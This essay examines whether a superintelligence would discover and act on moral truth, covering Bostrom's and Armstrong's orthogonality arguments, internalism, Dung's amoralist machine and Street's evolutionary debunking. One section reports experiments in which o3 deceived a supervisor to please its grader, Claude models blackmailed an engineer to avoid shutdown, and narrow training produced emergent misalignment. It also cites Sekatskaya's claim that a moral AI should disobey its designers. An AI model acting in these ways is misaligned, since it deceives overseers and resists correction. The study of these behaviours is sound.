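# Would a superintelligent AI discover moral truth and act on it? The orthogonality thesis, moral convergence and evolutionary debunking

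## Bostrom's and Armstrong's case that intelligence does not fix goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than any human could devote itself to something people find worthless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Some of its opponents expect moral convergence, meaning that sufficiently intelligent agents would reach the same true moral beliefs and be moved by them, whatever goals they started with.

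A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. Anyone who expects its intelligence to make it act morally must argue both that it would come to know what is morally right and that this knowledge would motivate it. If either claim is false, the AI could still do terrible things despite its intelligence, because it didn't know they were wrong or didn't care.

In this debate, a *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Playing the piano is a final goal for someone who plays for the love of it, but only a means for someone who plays just for the wages. *Instrumental rationality* is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A burglar who studies a household's routine and leaves no fingerprints has plenty of it.

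*Moral realism* is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. The first definition matters more here, because if moral truths varied with attitudes, differently built minds would have no common truths to converge on.

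*Judgement internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a woman who thinks she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need. Ordinarily she feels some motivation to keep it, and if she changes her mind, she becomes motivated to help the stranger instead. Internalists think her judgement guarantees some motivation, while externalists think the motivation depends on something else about her, such as a desire to do the right thing.

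### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist. One such agent wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another, the paperclip maximiser, wants as many paperclips as possible and has become the standard example. Bostrom thinks people resist such cases because they guess at a machine's motives by imagining a person. Even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

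Bostrom allows some exceptions, which is why the thesis covers "more or less" any goal. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motivations or the processing power to act on them. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions do not rule out a superintelligence with a pointless or wicked goal.

Bostrom's argument depends on his use of "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday arrives he minds the agony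 as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that. His argument requires only that the man could be excellent at forecasting and planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

(Whether the preference is irrational is itself in dispute. The philosopher Sharon Street has defended it, and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is a reply to her.)

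Another blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), calls Bostrom's move "a dubious definitional game". It suggests that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because someone really good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent. That would be a serious problem for Bostrom, but the post doesn't explain how planning skill would remove the preference, and Parfit's man already foresees his Tuesdays accurately. Bostrom also has a practical reason for his definition, since he wants to know what powerful systems would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), makes the point with a machine able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy. The machine would be just as powerful if we defined intelligence to exclude it because its goal was silly.

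Bostrom then turns to David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and that some desire is always required. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and gain no new motive from the learning. Bostrom welcomes the support but does not rely on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and the bare belief that killing is wrong can push an agent away from killing. Bostrom sees three ways in which the thesis could still hold:

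- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override the push. It feels some reluctance to kill, and wants paperclips more.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could master chemistry and military strategy without ever forming a belief about wrongness.
- The agent's mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, in which case a theory about what human beliefs can do would not apply to it.

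*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* rejects all three, with mixed success. The third does look weak, because Bostrom says it would work if designers could make such an alien system pursue any given final goal, which is the orthogonality thesis itself. The reply to the first assumes that moral beliefs, if they motivate at all, would do so decisively. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces overriding motivation. The reply to the second is harder to judge. The paper treats accurate beliefs, including moral ones, as part of intelligence, whereas Bostrom thinks a superb planner might do without the moral ones.

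Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. An agent might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully. An opponent of the thesis therefore has to show that skill at planning brings this faculty with it, and cannot assume that a mind good at one kind of thinking is good at every kind.

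### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom's paper mostly states the thesis and answers objections. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong made the positive case in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), which begins by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wants to be much less efficient could become intelligent or stay that way. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals of unmanageable complexity, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He makes no claim about whether an agent's goals would change as it became more intelligent.

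Armstrong's first step concerns agents that can exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes whatever action promises the most reward. It works with any reward signal, so one could reward it for making paperclips or for curing patients. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with the task of designing an AI that could run in our universe and would serve the super-agent's goal. If the super-agent would succeed, then the AI it designs is possible, even though the super-agent is not. Someone who denies that such an AI is possible for a particular goal must say that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong incentive would also fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, and that no course of training or evolution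 could ever produce one.

This step has a gap. Yudkowsky, who defends the thesis, notes that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that nobody could easily modify it to care about diamonds in the outside world. An AIXI rewarded for making paperclips would want the reward rather than paperclips. Yudkowsky does not think this harms the thesis, because he takes it to be about the whole space of possible designs, not every design in it. Given this limit, though, AIXI is better evidence that a powerful agent could work at any measurable task than that it could have any final goal.

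Armstrong's second step concerns human-level AIs that people could build, assuming they can build any. For some designs the point is immediate. A classical rational agent scores each available action *a* by its expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

which is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the probability of that outcome given the action multiplied by how much the agent values it. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Prediction goes into P and the goal goes into U, and a programmer can replace U without touching P.

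Many AI systems have no separate slot of this kind, and neither do people, so Armstrong offers other routes. Humans have wanted very different things, from sainthood to serial murder, and he thinks that if we could build human-level AIs at all, we could give them any goal that some human has had. To go beyond human goals, he uses the example of a person with a gun to their head, who will put great effort into almost any task. A programmer could build both gunman and victim into one system. The gunman part would be a simple monitor that checks whether paperclips are appearing and punishes the rest of the program if they are not. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The combined system would pass this test, even if the victim part wants only to survive.

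The third step concerns superintelligences that people could build, directly or through other AIs. Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable here, because the process that leads to a superintelligence might not be able to reach every goal. He distinguishes two ways he could be wrong. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence we build, directly or indirectly, could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range people have now. Incompleteness would be enough to refute him, but most of his opponents have convergence in mind, usually on some favoured morality.

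Armstrong argues against convergence by considering what designers could do to prevent it. Suppose a criminal syndicate is able to build a superintelligence and wants it to make the syndicate rich. If its members fear that the machine will discover ethics, they can program it not to care about morality, watch for changes in its goals, and test each version before it helps build the next. The early versions would help them, since an AI with the goal of enriching the syndicate would expect a successor with a different goal to be less likely to achieve that. For convergence to be true, every such attempt must fail, no matter who makes it or how well they understand the danger, and all the failures must lead to the same goals. Armstrong asks why anyone should expect this, since accidents and faulty engineering would more naturally produce a variety of goals.

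This makes convergence hard to believe, though a committed believer can accept what it implies. If moral truth compels every mind clever enough to see it, the syndicate's precautions fail for the same reason that perpetual-motion machines do, however many times it tries. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* makes a related point: any physical law would have looked very improbable to someone speculating about it long before its discovery. Armstrong himself thinks the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since some kinds of goal might well be impossible for a superintelligence to have.

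The Oracle argument doesn't depend on the designers. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose one is connected to a human-level AI that wants paperclips, of the kind the second step is meant to provide. The human-level AI asks how many paperclips will exist in fifty years if it buys a steel mill, if it bribes a minister, or if it starts a war over iron ore. It then takes the action for which the Oracle predicts the most paperclips. Together, the two make up a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips, even though the Oracle itself doesn't want them. Anyone who rejects this argument has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. That is hard to defend, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. A believer in convergence would have to hold that a superintelligence has this general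 skill when it pursues certain goals but loses it when someone uses it to pursue others.

This is perhaps Armstrong's best argument, and its defenders often reuse the idea behind it. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a version about tiny titanium cubes. A person who desperately needed money could work out, for pay, how to make as many cubes as possible, and would not give up just because cubes are boring. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without needing the money.

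Armstrong sees that his thesis bears on moral realism but sets that literature aside, saying that its disputes are contentious and that no experiment can currently settle them. This is a large omission, because the opponents he names rely on philosophical arguments of this sort. András Kornai, for example, starts from Alan Gewirth's attempt to show that every agent is rationally committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of all other agents. Armstrong does not examine Gewirth's reasoning, but argues that its supposed consequence for machines is very hard to believe. For agents that people could actually build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it, and he retreats to the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals.

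### What is possible and what is likely

Armstrong is discussing how probable it is that the thesis, a claim about which agents could exist, is true. That is different from how probable it is that the first superintelligence will have a bad goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal. The supplement on titanium cubes gives the same warning and adds that any method of making AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes well how much the thesis supports when it says that great skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal.

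Many readers have taken the thesis to mean more. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people in the effective altruism movement for moving between three claims: that a hostile superintelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so that a hostile one is nearly certain. It reports two small polls by its author on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility. The polls are too small to settle much, but the confusion is understandable because the word "orthogonality" suggests that intelligence and goals do not correlate.

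Bostrom also writes that an AI with a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This is a prediction about engineering and needs its own evidence, as do predictions in the other direction. The forum post suggests that perhaps most superintelligences will turn out benign simply because most developers want them to be. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic, because evolved intelligence comes with values built into what an organism learns. Even if that is right about evolved minds, the argument does not rule out a paperclip maximiser.

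Even on the modest reading, the orthogonality thesis, if true, would refute moral convergence, which is a claim about all sufficiently intelligent agents, whatever their starting goals, and so fails if a single exception is possible. A worried engineer learns much less from that possibility. As Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the thesis is consistent with a superintelligence being very likely to be moral.

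### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of instrumental intelligence but deny that this supports the usual argument for AI risk. They reconstruct that argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find efficient ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

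Müller and Cannon do not think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout would help either. A generally intelligent agent could think about its goals and revise them, as people do. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A purely instrumental agent, on the other hand, hardly seems dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about anything outside the game. To become a threat, it would have to step back from the game and notice that it needs electricity, or that people could switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an agent that could do this would not also notice that some goals are better than others. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing system. Believers in AI risk expect it to think of winning by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but never expect it to think that keeping a promise is better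 than breaking one.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since the definition of superintelligence requires it, and he leaves open how often it would do so. But he doubts that reflection would change the goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Since it has not yet changed its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always produce fewer of them.

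A paperclip maximiser would sometimes have reason to change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal for the sake of the paperclips. This reasoning is wide-ranging and goes well outside any single frame, and all of it is instrumental.

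Häggström addresses the thoughts that the Go player never has by distinguishing the ability to consider a proposition from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will not conclude that it is. Likewise, it can consider whether keeping promises is better, other things being equal. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", the answer is no, and the machine's intelligence prevents it from concluding otherwise.

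The reply succeeds against the charge that a machine capable of dangerous planning must also revise its own ends. An agent can step back from a plan to look for better means without acquiring any new standard for judging ends. Dung similarly holds that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. But the point about promises depends on reading "better" in terms of the machine's own goal, a reading that a moral realist will reject. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would be compelled to act on. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had also asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not simply see that another goal is worthier, and Häggström had answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip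 maximiser. He admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind at all.

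## Would knowing what is right move a superintelligence to do it?

The exception that Häggström concedes is the convergence view in its most serious form, and he had examined it before. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism as one of four possible weak points in Bostrom's theory, and judges the resulting criticisms "far from conclusive". As Dung reconstructs it, the argument from moral realism goes roughly like this:

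1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Those truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would necessarily have some motivation to do what is right.

If that motivation were also strong enough to override the machine's other goals, the superintelligence would be moral. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* concludes that a large part of Bostrom's graph of possible agents would then be empty. How anyone comes to know moral truths is a separate, hard question, but we can assume for now that the machine knows them.

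None of the premises is unusual. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study what morality is and how we could know about it, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, compared with 44.80% for externalism. But the argument needs both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many metaethicists hold both. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. That would make sense, because the more a moral truth resembles a truth of chemistry, the stranger it would be if believing it guaranteed a desire.

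### Dung's amoralist machine

Dung grants the strong internalism in the third premise and still rejects the conclusion. His reply starts from *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well in theory but do not care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers on famine relief and gives friends wise advice, but feels no motivation to act on any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor sincerely judges that anyone ought to do anything. One account, which goes back to the philosopher R. M. Hare, is that the professor uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory. Another is that the professor lacks real competence with moral words.

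Internalism, then, is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements, not a prediction about how learning ethics will affect anyone. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

A defender of convergence can object that Dung is now discussing a different agent. The argument was about a superintelligence that *knows* what is right. Knowing requires believing, and by internalist standards Dung's machine has no sincere moral beliefs. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rescue the argument, because "know" can mean two things. If it means being able to answer any moral question correctly and explain the answer, a superintelligence could plausibly do that, but internalism doesn't cover the ability alone, so nothing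 follows about motivation. If it means sincere judgement, motivation included, then internalism applies, but intelligence no longer guarantees the knowledge, since a machine could have all the professor's abilities and be just as indifferent. The argument seems to work only if "know" changes meaning partway through, much as Müller and Cannon say "intelligence" does in the argument for AI risk.

So Dung answers the argument from internalism, but not the view that the professor is missing a piece of understanding and that anyone who had it would care. On that view the professor is like a colour-blind expert on optics, and a superintelligence with the same gap would be worse than ordinary people at grasping something. Dung says that the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with intelligence. That fits Hare's account better than the account based on incompetence with a moral word, since a clever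 learner can usually overcome such incompetence. Dung could reply that here the incompetence consists in the missing motivation, so study would not remove it. The believer in convergence would then have to describe the missing insight without mentioning that it moves people, and internalism doesn't supply that description.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, *conditional internalism*, on which a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates a person who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed person could then judge that she ought to visit a sick friend and feel no inclination to go. If the condition is psychological normality, the view implies nothing about whether moral judgements would motivate a paperclip maximiser, which is not psychologically normal.

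The version about practical rationality looks more promising for convergence, because a superintelligence sounds like the most rational thing there could be. But if practical rationality means choosing good means to one's ends, it is hard to see why it should turn a moral judgement into a motive. An efficient burglar can agree that burglary is wrong and still burgle. If practical rationality means responding properly to moral reasons, someone still has to show that a superintelligence would be rational in that sense, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

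### Does morality come with general learning?

An opponent of Bostrom can concede that a superintelligence need not be moral and still argue that it probably would be. The philosopher Peter Railton took this approach in 2020, in a passage that Dung quotes. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and to what matters for forming accurate beliefs depend on each other. An AI that became very good at general problem-solving would therefore probably have acquired moral sensitivity too, and its developers might find that sensitivity "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Railton does not say that this would hold for every possible superintelligence, but his claim, if true, would remove much of the reason to worry.

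Dung again answers that a system can have moral ability without moral motivation. That is a good reply to the claim that ability must bring motivation, but a weaker one to Railton. If systems that learn to notice suffering usually also learn to care about it, ordinary training would seldom produce the machine Dung describes, even though such a machine is possible.

The human evidence for such a link is ambiguous. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that moral insensitivity impairs other abilities, while Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-life amoralists. In a summary of his article, Dung also reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's argument that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had driven from their posts, so they needed no special moral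 insight to oppose it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes the bolder claim that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, and what is likely depends partly on the values of the people who wrote its training data. Given "Killing innocent people is", it will continue with something like "morally wrong", and practically never with "a type of motor sport". For the same reason, a model designing a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material.

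The paper also argues that any mind that did separate knowledge from values would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, and the real world has far more. On this view, a mind needs values to determine what it can ignore.

A superintelligence does need some way of telling what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. Chess programs play far better than any person without going through 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, and their only goal is winning. The point about training data also gives less support to moral convergence than it might seem to, because convergence is supposed to bring agents to the truth from any starting point. A model that absorbs the values of the people who wrote its training data has inherited those values, and it would have inherited different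 ones from the writings of a slave-owning society.

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that if moral truth resembles mathematical truth, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial should all reach the same results. Sekatskaya thinks this gives "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would agree in their moral values. Elsewhere in the paper, Sekatskaya makes the stronger claim that an AI *will* align itself with the objective values if moral realism is true and the AI is a genuine moral agent. But Sekatskaya also holds that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, because a free agent can choose to do wrong. If so, realism could at most secure agreement about what is right, and an AI that agreed with us could still want something different. Sekatskaya adds that an AI that knew what was right would have a duty to disobey its designers wherever their values were mistaken.

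### What moves current models

Dung's own evidence about likelihood comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Developers can choose nearly any reward, and the system will become good at collecting it even when the result is senseless. Some video-game agents, for example, score points by circling indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire broad, real-world competence from just any reward. Language models have some of that competence, and researchers have begun to test what drives their behavior.

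A well-behaved model may be doing what its developers want or what it expects the *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, to reward. These are usually the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's model o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could succeed only by breaking the promise.

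The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that an honest answer would fail the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, produced similar results.

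The late version behaves rather like Dung's amoralist, since it can state the norm but is barely motivated by it. It is not a counterexample to internalism, because knowing that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty is different from judging that lying is wrong. The result matters more for how likely it is that an AI would know what is right and not be moved by it. It suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about reward, and that a model may keep its promises mainly because it thinks doing so will be rewarded. The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it is weak evidence about how other systems will turn out.

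In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that does this. The model calls the situation an ethical grey area, notes that its plan might count as blackmail, and goes ahead because it judges its assigned goal more important. Here too, a model can describe the moral problem without being moved enough by it to act differently. Anthropic's researchers found a more encouraging result when they tried to correct such behaviour.

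Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, although in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself. In a separate experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

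This is the best support for Railton among these experiments. Learning the reasons against an action reduced misbehaviour more than learning not to do it, and the effect carried over to unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic chose the reasons. Claude had rewritten the advice to fit the constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour was 19 times as common. The researchers showed that developers can instil a set of values by explaining it, and the method does not obviously require those values to be good. They did not test whether a model indifferent to morality would come to care about it simply by finding out what was true.

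Training can spread bad values in the same way. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study, which trained GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

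Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced the effect with data that contained nothing harmful. They trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on wrong answers to mathematics problems, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, over 60% were, with little loss of general ability. The model stated wrong answers when asked, but it still ranked the true ones higher in multiple-choice tests.

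Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained models on single false facts. The more strongly a model still represented the truth afterwards, the worse it behaved. For 11 of 12 facts, telling the model to assert the falsehood also led to worse behavior than giving it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They suspect the harm comes from making a model assert what it does not believe.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Domingues and colleagues point out that most such studies have an AI judge score answers to about fifty questions or fewer, and that the rates change with the questions and the judge. Using 3,202 test items, they found that models with nearly identical overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. It is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects.

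Even so, emergent misalignment partly supports both sides. Values in these models are linked to one another, and apparently to truthfulness, so developers cannot easily change one without changing the others. This at least resembles the entanglement Railton describes, and it makes a model's values easier to worsen as well as easier to improve. But a modest amount of training also gave the same model much worse values at nearly the same level of ability, as Bostrom would expect.

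The human writing that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* credits with teaching models ethics seems to teach them villainy too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied patterns inside models that correspond to types of character. By adjusting a single pattern, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched these patterns, they found stories about villains and domination.

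None of these experiments can refute a claim about minds far beyond today's models, because a believer in convergence can always say that o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were not intelligent enough to see moral truth properly. The experiments do count against the hope that fluency in moral reasoning, which these models already have, leads to good conduct.

### Avoiding the truth or ignoring it

People might also learn the truth about morality and fail to act on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that a future society with superintelligent advisers would settle on the correct moral view and act on it, even if moral realism is true. If moral truth does not depend on our attitudes, it may be very far from anything we now want, and most people might find it alien.

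What people would do then depends on whether moral beliefs motivate by themselves. If they do, as internalism holds, learning the truth would give people a motive to act against their own interests, so they might prefer not to learn it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something like this happens when we avoid lectures about our duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people could accept the correct morality and carry on as before, as many of us do when we agree that we ought to give and then don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might conclude that nothing justifies putting a partner's interests above a stranger's, but few people would cancel the present because of that possibility.

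The externalist view applies to AIs almost unchanged. A machine with no interest in doing right could learn the correct morality in full and keep making paperclips.

The internalist half carries over, but Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which guards its goal, has reason to avoid beliefs that would bring new motives. It would probably be better at this than a person dodging a charity appeal. Once it had formed sincere moral beliefs, though, it would already have the motives if internalism is true, and could only weigh them against its other goals. It might also need to study human morality closely to predict what people will do. If understanding morality were enough to make an agent care about it, this study would put the maximiser's original goal at risk.

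People may find moral truth unwelcome because they have partners, comforts and loyalties to protect, but an AI might have none of these. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting particular things that one takes to be good, such as helping the poor, from wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. They see little sign that people today care much about the latter. A developer might be able to give an AI that goal, and the AI would then try to follow moral truth however strange it was. The orthogonality thesis permits this goal along with all the others, but developers may not choose it. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview. A company deciding what its AI should value has strong reason to do the same.

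## Street's evolutionary challenge to moral realism and the third-factor replies

The argument from moral realism rests on the assumption that moral truths are knowable. Whether people know any is disputed, and the best-known reason for doubt comes from biology. Natural selection shaped the minds with which we make moral judgements, and it favours creatures that leave many descendants, whether or not their moral beliefs are true. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, our moral beliefs therefore lose their justification.

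### How a belief's origins can undermine it

The philosopher Richard Joyce explains the idea with an imaginary pill. As Shafer-Landau (2012) describes it in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, the pill makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and then forget having taken it. Suppose you learn that such pills exist and that you may have swallowed one. You have learned nothing about the battle, which Napoleon did lose. But you no longer have any reason to think your belief depends on what happened there, so you should suspend judgement until you can look it up.

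News of the pill *undercuts* your belief. It takes away your justification but leaves open whether the belief is true. A newly discovered dispatch announcing a French victory, by contrast, would be evidence that the belief is false. In another example, from Shafer-Landau, a man says that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish because he assumed the number was the same as the American trade deficit for 2011. We can dismiss his figure without having any idea how many fish there are. In the same way, a debunker can challenge our moral beliefs without claiming to know what is right.

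Shafer-Landau doubts that natural selection is much like the pill. A debunker needs evidence that selection really did produce our moral beliefs. If the mere possibility of a pill were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs, because an evil demon might have planted almost any of them. The pill also produces a belief by itself, whereas selection may only incline us toward certain beliefs and leave us room to think. Abolitionists in the American South before the Civil War rejected slavery although their time and place pushed them to accept it, so perhaps people can resist evolutionary pressures too.

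So a debunker has to show that selection has deeply influenced our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use debunking arguments against only some moral beliefs. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, thinks this selective use is hard to combine with debunking morality as a whole. Sharon Street has made the most influential case that selection's influence is deep, and her argument covers all our values.

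### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with how a creature's values affect its chances of having descendants. An animal that treated danger to its life as a reason for doing something would run off cliffs, and one that treated kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own young, so neither would leave many offspring. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a good turn. We would expect these judgements if natural selection had a large part in forming them.

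Street thinks that we inherit urges older and simpler than judgements, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, or a chimpanzee's tendency to favour another that has groomed it. Selection worked on urges like these, and our considered judgements grew out of them, so different urges would have led us to different judgements. A male lion often kills cubs that are not his, and their mother soon accepts him as a mate. We might see nothing wrong with this if we had evolved as lions did. If we had evolved like social insects, we might think our own survival good only insofar as it served the community. Street admits that the details are speculative and rests her argument on the general outline.

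She then asks realists how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. Suppose they say the two are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had given us the true one. Realists who deny any relation should therefore conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

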